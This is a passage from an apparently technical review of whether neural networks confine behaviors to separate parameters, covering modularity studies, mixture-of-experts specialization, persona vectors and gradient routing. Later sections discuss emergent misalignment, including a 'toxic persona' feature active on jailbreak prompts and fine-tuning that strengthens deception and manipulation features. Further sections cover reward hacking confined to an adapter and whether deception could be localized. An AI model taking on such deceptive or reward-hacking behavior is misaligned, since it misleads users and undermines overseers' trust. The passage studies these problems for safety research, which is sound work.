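After retraining, the representation of place names had moved from later layers to earlier ones, often into neurons that had previously responded to similar words and now responded to both. This fits the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several of them. A neuron that helps to recognize cities may also respond to something unrelated that seldom occurs in the same text, in which case deleting the neuron damages the network's ability to recognize both.

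### Separate weights for separate steps

Neurons may be the wrong unit to look at. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare neurons to wires that can carry signals for several computations, even when each computation has its own weights. To find those weights, they freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight. They train the mask to preserve performance on one part of the task, with a penalty that pushes it to remove all other weights.

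They first trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. When a simple feedforward network kept only its weights for addition, it added the numbers even when the input called for multiplication. An LSTM, a type of network that processes its input in steps, mostly gave invalid answers instead, so its two operations were more closely intertwined.

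The next task was to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Both the LSTM and the feedforward network learned addition twice, although one set of weights would have been enough. In the LSTM, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In the feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether two computations use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they are the same computation. They suspect that it is hard for networks to send data from different places to a single shared part.

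When a network has several copies of a skill, the skill looks localized even though it isn't. Deleting one copy removes the skill on the kind of input tested, but another copy still performs it on other kinds of input.

In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues also found weights that mattered for only one class. Removing the airplane weights made the network classify many airplanes as birds or ships, presumably because all three tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Accuracy on the other classes barely dropped.

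In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks use separate weights for the parts of a single task. They trained networks to pick which of four images broke a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They then learned a mask to select the weights for each half of the rule, and tested those weights alone and the network without them. If the halves are separate, deleting the weights for "inside" should harm judgments about "inside" much more than judgments about "touching".

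This happened in many of the image networks and in small language models that judged grammatical agreement, though the separation was rarely perfect. In some image networks whose rule combined contact with the number of shapes, a small, separate subnetwork handled contact, while counting seemed to be spread out. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in the language models but not in the image networks.

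Choosing which of many thousands of weights to keep is a form of training, so a mask can create an ability that the original network didn't have in that form. Lepori and colleagues checked for this by learning masks for networks with random weights. All but three of their results were stronger than in those random networks. They also left out dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, because it makes networks more robust to losing a part. Networks trained with dropout might therefore look less modular in these tests.

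These two studies provide the best evidence that ordinary training can give separate functions their own weights. Their tests measure whether a function can be deleted without damaging others, but not how quickly it would return. The tasks also have clearly defined parts, and nobody knows how to divide "virology" or "flattery" that way.

Different kinds of factual knowledge may also be stored partly in separate parameters. In *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024) studied text about people and things that had changed or had only recently appeared. This text produced larger gradients in some layers than in others, and concentrating updates on those layers improved further training. They conclude that two types of knowledge about these subjects are stored in different sets of parameters. However, a whole layer is a large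 region, and a large gradient shows where training would change the network most, which isn't necessarily where the network stores what it already knows.

### Clusters of connections

Another approach looks only at a network's connections, not at what the network does. A network is clusterable if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained image classifiers are often more clusterable than networks with random weights. Its predecessor, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), also studied image classifiers, including some trained on random data that they couldn't learn. Pruning made these networks more clusterable, but no more than deleting that many weights would anyway, and training them for 1,000 epochs without pruning had no effect. The researchers conclude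 that clusters are a by-product of learning something.

Developers can also encourage clusters directly. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) arrange the neurons in space and penalize long connections, which produces modular networks on many simple tasks. They suggest that brains are modular partly because long connections use more resources, whereas a neuron's position within a layer of an ordinary network doesn't affect the loss.

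Csordás and colleagues object that clusters in the wiring needn't correspond to functions. A group of tightly connected neurons could serve every task, and one task could use a few weights from every group. So even a strongly clustered network might have no part a developer could delete to remove one behavior.

### What learned experts specialize in

A mixture of experts seems more likely than an ordinary network to develop a region for each subject, because its router sends each token to only a few experts. Early studies disagreed about whether this happens. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports "context-independent specialization", in which the router chooses experts based on the token rather than the surrounding text. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found high specialization in their model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) counts them among the researchers who think experts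 specialize in broad subjects such as coding and biology.

In recent models, context does seem to affect which experts process a word. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, put the word "apple" into everyday text and into program code and recorded which experts processed it in gpt-oss-20b, an open model. The experts were mostly the same in the first layer but diverged in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that *OpenMoE* found otherwise because its model hadn't been trained for long enough.

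They trace the choice of experts to the vector that the router receives. The router multiplies this vector by a matrix, so similar vectors must activate similar sets of experts. Specialization therefore results from how the whole network represents text. But the pattern can be hard to interpret. In the deeper layers of some models, texts on unrelated subjects activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them, and different ones once it began to write. A developer who chose experts to delete based on which were active during reading could miss those that matter when the model answers.

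In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested directly whether each expert has a single subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, most of which are fairly easy to interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its features would fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty random features would have fallen into about 16.6 groups, so the experts had some thematic unity, but not much.

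Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization and give two reasons for it. First, unrelated features are seldom active at the same time, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Second, developers usually add a penalty to make the router use all the experts about equally. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts. Wang and colleagues cite a related finding that models lose their specialization when developers apply such a penalty to small batches. The degree of specialization can therefore depend on a setting that developers choose for efficiency.

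Newer studies also find specialization at a finer scale than the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as one in OLMoE that handles citations in patents and legal texts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the individual neurons important for a subject are concentrated in a few experts. But the sets for different subjects overlap, and each of those experts also contains neurons for other subjects.

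Recent work therefore largely agrees that experts specialize, but not that they divide up subjects in a way that would let a developer remove one. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) adds that specialization on real text is still hard to measure. Researchers who want an expert to represent a subject generally have to assign the subject to it, as DEMix does with domain labels. GRAM, by Roland and colleagues, likewise has no learned router.

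### A direction for a trait

Dispositions look more compact than subjects, at least in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how Chen and colleagues compute persona vectors. Their method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and collects the model's activations in two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

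v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer. Besides steering a model with v, developers can watch the activation along it to see whether the model is drifting toward the trait. Later work extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and combined them by addition.

Research on emergent misalignment has found something similar for whole characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that most effectively steers a normal model toward misbehavior. In pretraining text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a different identity. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent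 a kind of character more than a single trait.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

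*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a finding by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning makes a model generally misaligned more easily than it makes the model misbehave on only one task. A villainous character that already exists in the model would also explain this finding, because selecting that character may be a smaller change than learning to act badly in some situations and well in others.

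### Doubts about a single villain

Several results suggest that a single villainous character controlled by a single switch is too simple an explanation for misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The models may contain several characters, or several traits that fine-tuning can change separately.

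*Position* (2026) reports misalignment after fine-tuning on harmless data. After training on examples that expressed aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers counted as misaligned (5.9%). After training on preferences about toilet humor and similar subjects, 47 of 1,039 did (4.5%). An earlier experiment with deliberately bad code had found 4.0%. If aesthetic preferences can produce as much misalignment as malicious code, low rates like these are poor evidence that fine-tuning has activated a malicious persona. These models also gave many incoherent answers, and Domingues and colleagues warn that common tests can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability.

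*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

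These doubts mainly concern the cause of emergent misalignment and how well a single score describes it. The steering experiments still show that changing one feature can change a model's behavior, but fine-tuned models may not all rely on that feature.

### The switch and the machinery behind it

To play a character, a network needs a mechanism that selects the character, such as a villain rather than the assistant, and the knowledge and skills to write its lines, such as grammar, chemistry and planning. The selection mechanism could be compact even if all characters share the same knowledge and skills.

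The smallest possible LoRA adapter shows how little a switch requires. Its two matrices shrink to two lists of numbers, a and b, and the layer's output becomes

Wx + b(a · x)

The adapter adds a fixed direction b, scaled by how well the input x matches a. Adding a persona vector is the same operation, except that its strength doesn't depend on the input. If x and b each have 4,096 entries, the adapter has 8,192 parameters, far too few to hold a language or a science.

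In *An Emergent Mirage*, training a single adapter induced misalignment, as did training the full set. Such an adapter learns from narrow examples, so a misaligned model that can discuss history or write a poem must be relying on the frozen weights to do so. The steering experiments support this conclusion more directly because they don't add adapters.

A behavior can depend on a single direction in the activations without being confined to a small set of parameters, because many parts of the network may contribute to that direction. Suppressing the villain's direction could remove the villain and leave other abilities intact, which would pass the tests of removal and selectivity. But the villain's knowledge would remain in the network, and a little fine-tuning might restore the character through another direction.

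The evidence that a language model's characters share machinery is indirect. They all read and write the same tokens, and Csordás and colleagues found that shared inputs and outputs encourage networks to share weights. But the same researchers also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for some combinations of commands. Those weights often failed on other combinations, although the same rules applied, so the full network must have used extra weights for particular combinations. A language model could likewise learn some skills separately for the characters that use them, for instance if the only people who pick locks in its training text are burglars.

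### Routing a character's text to its own parameters

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that routes all of a character's training text to dedicated parameters and then deletes those parameters. GRAM's modules correspond to subjects, and the removable adapter in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* corresponds to a behavior.

The closest existing case is *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), which gives each of four styles (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough) its own LoRA adapter on a frozen model. A small classifier selects which adapters to switch on for each request, and it chose the intended combination for 426 of 499 test requests. This shows that developers can store a manner of speaking in separate parameters and select it automatically. But the frozen model supplies everything else, and it had already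 learned from all kinds of speakers.

A participant in an online discussion has proposed a different method for reinforcement learning. Interpretability tools would first find the directions in the activations that correspond to changes of character. If P is the projection onto those directions, any change G to a matrix that writes into the activations splits into two parts:

G = PG + (I − P)G

The first part would go into a large adapter, and the second into the model's weights as usual. Developers could watch the adapter for sudden changes, trace them to particular training environments, and delete the adapter at the end. According to the proposal, this gives the model no incentive to deceive the tools, because they don't prevent it from learning what it otherwise would. Another participant planned to try routing harmful traits, but the discussion contains no results.

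This method would sort changes by direction, whereas gradient routing sorts them by training example. It would confine changes in character only as far as the chosen directions capture them, and it would not show whether a character has its own mechanism.

A small experiment could test that. Suppose a researcher writes many conversations with two characters, a doctor and a smuggler, who talk about the same range of subjects. Some invented facts appear only in the doctor's lines, some only in the smuggler's, and some in both. Knowing one fact doesn't help anyone guess another.

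The researcher would first train an ordinary model and ask the doctor about the smuggler's facts. Correct answers would show that the doctor has access to what the model learned from the smuggler. Wrong answers would be ambiguous, because the model may have learned that the doctor doesn't know such things. To check, the researcher could fine-tune the doctor on four fifths of the smuggler's facts and test the remaining fifth, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned facts. If the doctor then answered correctly about that fifth, the model already had the knowledge and the doctor had only lacked access to it.

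To find where the knowledge is, the researcher would train a second model with a removable module for the smuggler. They would label half of the smuggler's conversations, let the other half train the whole network, and put the facts to be tested in the unlabeled half. The module would stay off during the doctor's lines so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Strict masks on all the smuggler's lines would make the test trivial, because facts that appear nowhere else could only end up in the module.

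| After deleting the smuggler's module | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The smuggler's manner disappears, but the model still knows the unlabeled facts | The module holds the switch, and the characters share most of the machinery |
| The manner and the facts both disappear | What the model learns from a character collects with that character |
| The smuggler's manner remains | The core learned it from unlabeled text or built it from features of other speakers |
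| The doctor gets worse too | The doctor depends on the module despite the precautions |

In the third case, a model trained without the smuggler's lines would help tell the two explanations apart. If it could also play a convincing smuggler after a short description, just as the autoencoder could represent digits it had never seen, no choice of region would remove the character.

The second outcome would need two further checks. The test with four fifths of the facts would show whether the facts were still in the core but accessible only in the smuggler's voice. The other check is to train a model whose module receives the same amount of conversation, selected at random from both characters. If deleting that module removed the unlabeled facts just as completely, they would have collected there because the module had a head start, not because of the smuggler's character.

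## Does the difficulty of localization show that it is rare by default?

An experiment like the one with the doctor and the smuggler would give direct evidence about characters. Without it, one can try to infer what ordinary training does from the trouble researchers have had in confining behaviors on purpose:

1. Confining a behavior to a chosen region takes labels, masks and extra training, and it has side effects.
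2. If ordinary training tended to confine behaviors, it would take much less.
3. So ordinary training rarely confines them.

No published paper appears to make this argument in full, but researchers have defended parts of it. Ghosal and colleagues argue in their 2025 work on memorized stories that current training methods inherently mix memorized text with general language ability. In the online discussion of the original gradient routing work, one developer attributed the heavy penalties in the digit experiment to networks' strong tendency to learn features that many classes share. A commenter added that modular networks had never caught on because a single combined model can share its parameters in the best way. Another commenter, however, expected that once a model has learned grammar, it would be fairly easy to separate subjects that people already divide among professions, such as software,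 biology and creative writing.

The developers also gave two reasons why the drawbacks of gradient routing might remain too great. The structure that trainers want might be unnatural for neural networks, or gradient routing might be a poor way to produce it. Only the first reason would be evidence about ordinary training.

### Costs that came from the method

The first premise was more accurate in 2024 than it is now. On Wikipedia, SGTM avoided most of the performance penalty of activation masks while using the same text and trying to remove the same subject. So most of the original penalty can't have come from how strongly networks mix biology with everything else.

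The damage from deleting a region is also a poor measure of how rare localization is by default, because much of that damage comes from co-adaptation, which a trainer can reduce. Trainers don't always need many labels either, as the results of GRAM and GRAFT show.

Roland and colleagues find it surprising that GRAM, adapters and separately fine-tuned copies all come close to matching filtering, because the three methods use the specialist text in different ways. They conclude that in their setting it makes little difference whether a trainer separates the data, trains on it in sequence or mixes it. That would be odd if networks strongly favored storing virology together with everything else.

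The first premise is still partly true, because trainers have to choose regions and tune settings, and models still get worse at neighboring subjects. But the second premise is weaker than the first.

### A tidy network could still need masks

Even if every behavior had its own neurons, a trainer would need labels and masks to choose which neurons those were. The neurons in a layer start with random weights drawn in the same way, and swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. So ordinary training is no more likely to put virology in neurons 1 to 64 than in any other 64. A trainer would need labels and masks whether localization is rare or common, so this need is not evidence either way.

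The same problem affects some controls. Cloud and colleagues also trained their digit autoencoder on all ten digits without routing or penalties. A decoder that received only the bottom half of the code rebuilt the digits 0–4 with an error of 0.08 and 5–9 with an error of 0.09, so the bottom half didn't specialize in 5–9. But the bottom half is only one of about 601 million ways to choose 16 of the code's 32 numbers. If 5–9 had 16 numbers of their own in random positions, about eight would typically fall in each half, and this test could miss the separation.

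A network might also divide its work along lines that don't match the trainer's labels. Suppose one group of neurons processes tables of measurements, whether they come from a virology paper or a cookbook, and another group processes citations. Virology would then be hard to confine, even though many of the network's behaviors were localized. Golechha and colleagues (2025), cited by Roland and colleagues, rewarded a network for forming clusters that don't interact. The network used smaller circuits, but its clusters didn't specialize more by task.

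Finally, a behavior can be represented compactly, as a direction in the activations, even though many parts of the network contribute to it. In that case, a trainer might struggle to route a villainous character's text to 64 neurons.

### How far difficulty should change the odds

A standard way to weigh evidence is to ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis. Suppose that researchers would have trouble forcing a behavior into a chosen region with probability 0.9 if localization is rare by default, and with probability 0.6 if it is common. The second number is high because of all the ways a tidy network could still frustrate a trainer. The ratio of the two is

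0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Someone who started out 50% confident that localization is rare should become 60% confident. These probabilities, like the others in the table, are invented, but they illustrate why the type of experiment matters.

| Observation | Probability if rare | Probability if common | Ratio | Belief after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a behavior into a chosen region is difficult | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
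| Deleting that region from an unrouted model does nothing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 50% |
| A thorough search of an unrouted model finds no region | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |

The control in the children's story experiment (second row) shows that the masks caused the localization, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the unrouted model stored its knowledge of forests in some other small set of neurons.

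Five experiments of the first kind count for little more than one if they were all difficult because they used the same immature method. If they were independent, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 each would multiply to about 7.6, enough to raise a 50% belief to 88%.

A control without routing is more informative when there are few places where a behavior could gather. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes a fine-tuning experiment that trained two adapters on every transcript without routing. With one adapter deleted, the model hacked when told to in roughly 80% of tasks, averaged over the two possible deletions. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, both must have been at least about 60%, twice the model's rate before fine-tuning. The learned hacking had therefore not gathered in one adapter. This is evidence against spontaneous localization that doesn't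 depend on how hard localization was to force, but it comes from a single training run, and hacking could still have had its own neurons within each adapter.

By the same reasoning, easy success is evidence that localization is common. The invented probability of 0.9 for difficulty when localization is rare leaves only 0.1 for easy success, compared with 0.4 when localization is common. One easy success would then lower a 50% belief in rarity to 20%, and GRAM's results with virology look like a fairly easy success. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to argue that networks can be easy to divide even if they rarely become divided without intervention.

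### Two meanings of "rare"

That position is coherent if ordinary training puts no pressure on where a behavior ends up. Imagine a layer of 1,000 neurons and 21 skills, each of which uses 100 neurons chosen at random, and suppose a neuron can serve several skills without any harm or benefit. Only about 12% of the first skill's neurons would serve no other skill, because 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Deleting all 100 would remove about 10 neurons from each of the other skills. Localization would be rare, but only by chance. A trainer could reserve 100 neurons for the first skill without harming any skill, since the other 900 would be plenty for the rest.

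The other reading is that localization is rare because ordinary training favors shared features, which lower the loss. In the earlier example of virology and vaccine design, a network needs 10 features if it shares the three common ones and 13 if it keeps the subjects separate. Separate copies also learn from less data. With 40 million tokens about virology and 60 million about vaccine design, a shared feature can learn from all 100 million, while each copy learns only from the tokens on its own subject.

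The names "indifference" and "resistance" are labels for these two readings, not established theories. Their predictions differ in four areas:

| | Indifference | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled examples | A head start in the region can last | The core keeps relearning whatever is cheaper to share |
| Lasting cost with the region switched on | None, if the method is good | Some, even with a good method |
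| Larger models | The cost is small at any size | Lack of space matters less, but lack of examples can still matter |
| Related skills | They suffer no more than unrelated ones | They suffer most |

The theorem by Ghosal and colleagues describes a bias toward small weights, which favors mixing even where mixing doesn't lower the loss, so it doesn't exactly fit either reading. A trainer might be able to overcome this bias with masks without raising the loss much in the long run.

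### Checking the predictions

The results with missing labels seem to favor indifference, since GRAM and SGTM both kept out of the core much of what their models might have learned from unlabeled text. But a region that reduces errors would have some of this effect on either reading. The agent with two experts is closer to what we would expect from resistance, because without a trained gate its specialization faded on average as training continued.

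Releasing the masks partway through training would be a better test. A trainer would route virology for the first half of a run, then remove all labels and masks and train normally on the same mixture of text. If the loss doesn't depend on where virology is stored, most of it should stay in the region. If sharing parameters with other knowledge lowers the loss, the core should gradually learn virology too, and deleting the region should remove less of it the longer the unmasked training runs. Nobody appears to have done this with a language model.

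Lasting harm to performance has to be measured before deletion, with the region switched on. In the 200-million-parameter runs, GRAM did better than an ordinary model on the restricted domain it was allowed to use and almost as well on general text, as indifference predicts. However, GRAM's core also learns from some of the restricted text, so the separation was incomplete. The children's story experiments included a setting with complete separation, and there the model did worse on both general stories and the topics it kept than when the core could learn from everything. Roland and colleagues also suspect that training on all the restricted domains at once helps GRAM with each of them, which would be a direct benefit of sharing.

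An experiment with Wikipedia's biology articles gives similar evidence. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model with strict masks and a small region for biology, it was poor at biology even before they deleted the region. It did much better when they enlarged the region and let the biology articles train some shared weights. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the poor performance came from the small region and how much from the lack of sharing.

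Ghosal and colleagues come closer to separating them. On the same repeated stories, strict masks did lasting harm to performance, while sinks combined with shared neurons that every story could train did not. They also tried the sinks in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text plus some repeated children's stories. Deleting the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and the models still predicted ordinary text as well as normally trained models did. So a more localized arrangement performed about as well, and ordinary training hadn't found it. This supports indifference or a mild bias toward mixing for the details of individual stories, while the harm from strict masks supports resistance for the general features that many stories teach.

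Results from larger models don't show whether networks resist localization. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the region became a smaller share of the model, and Ghosal and colleagues report that the benefits of sinks grow with size. But even if networks do resist localization, its drawbacks should shrink in larger models if small ones lack the space to store features twice. The developer who called the digit split unnatural didn't expect a larger network to make it easier. He thought routing a few classes and training on the rest normally might help.

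The clearest evidence for resistance comes from subjects related to biology. After deletion, SGTM's penalty was much larger on medicine, chemistry and the environment than on culture, geography and history. Some of this would happen under any method, because a model that knows less biology is bound to be worse at predicting medical articles. Isolating the effect of confinement would require measuring the penalty on medicine with the region still on.

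The results suggest that it matters little where networks store specialized details, but that networks benefit from sharing the features that several subjects use. If so, the difficulty of confining virology depends heavily on how much ordinary biology the trainer tries to confine with it.

### From virology to planning and deception

Most of the evidence concerns subjects with their own vocabulary and documents, such as virology. Planning, by contrast, appears in recipes, chess commentary, business emails and crime novels. Cloud and colleagues suggest that capabilities may become entangled when many different training objectives reinforce them. Planning seems an obvious candidate, so the resistance reading is more plausible for planning than for virology. But this is a guess based on the kind of skill planning is, since none of the routing experiments tried to confine it.

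Deception is hard to label because a sentence such as "The train leaves at six" can be a lie or an honest answer, depending on what the speaker believes. Cloud and colleagues call the choice of data for localizing broad capabilities an open problem. Routing deception would therefore probably be difficult wherever the network stored it. If the probability of difficulty were 0.95 when localization is rare and 0.9 when it is common, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, and observing difficulty would raise a 50% belief that localization is rare to only about 51%.

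Deception also involves an ability and a tendency. To predict the dialogue in a spy novel, a model must track what one character wants another to believe. The same ability helps it predict negotiations, lessons and fraud investigations, so it probably shares features with many other skills. A tendency to deceive users could be much smaller, if all it does is switch that ability on. A trainer who failed to confine the ability would therefore learn little about whether the tendency could be confined. The developers of gradient routing say in a later research agenda that they aren't sure how to define capabilities and dispositions precisely, or whether the distinction will help them improve the method.

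Reward hacking is the best-studied disposition in this literature. In the number game, the researchers ran the GRAFT model with only the forget adapter on, and they conclude that by the end of training all the hacking was localized in that adapter. This shows that a trainer can confine a new tendency. But the pretrained weights were frozen, so the result doesn't show where pretraining puts the tendencies it creates. The model could also already write a fake test, so the adapter may have had to store little more than when to write one.

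A character's goals might not be stored anywhere in the weights. If a user asks a model to play a spy who is after a certain document, the goal comes from the prompt. The weights only need general machinery for working out what someone with that goal would do, and the same machinery can be used to play the detective chasing the spy. A goal that the Assistant pursued across all conversations would be different, because training would have had to build it into the weights. The virology experiments don't show whether such a goal would take up a few parameters or many.

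### Different failures and unrepresentative tests

A defender of the argument can cite evidence that doesn't depend on a chosen region. Searches of finished models can cover any part of the network, yet they couldn't cleanly remove memorized stories. The developers of gradient routing also failed to turn it into a fine-tuning method, and REX left much of the hazardous biology outside the experts it had prepared. Because these failures have different weaknesses as evidence, together they support the argument more strongly than five versions of the same experiment would. Ghosal and colleagues also observed that the losses on repeated and new stories fell together during training, whereas networks that memorize wrong labels tend to do so in a separate phase. That fits the idea that memorizing a story and learning English use the same mechanisms, although learning English would lower both losses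 even if they didn't.

The defender's best evidence is the version of GRAM in which restricted stories could always update the core. Even though each topic had a module available, what the model learned about the topic wasn't confined to that module. But the test was somewhat biased against localization, because the core had almost ten times as many neurons as each module, and most of what a model can learn from a simple story about aliens is ordinary English.

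A critic can answer that some localization occurs without any routing during training. Random strings were fairly easy to delete, and some small networks used separate weights for separate operations. Ghosal and colleagues also cite earlier work that removed personal information, and text that a model had memorized with a distinctive trigger, by finding the components responsible.

The critic's more serious objection is that "rare" describes a proportion, and nobody has a list of all of a language model's behaviors from which to draw a fair sample. Researchers choose behaviors to confine because they are dangerous, and dangerous knowledge often overlaps with useful knowledge. One commenter described removing virology while keeping cell biology as about the hardest task imaginable. Difficulty with such cases can't show what is typical of a model's behaviors.

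Given this objection, the difficulty of localization does not show that localization is rare in general. It still supports a narrower claim that matters more to a developer. Ordinary training often mixes the knowledge people most want to remove most thoroughly with the rest. To find out how common localization is overall, researchers would have to list behaviors without regard to how separable they look, search for each one in a normally trained model, and apply the removal, selectivity and relearning tests to whatever they found.
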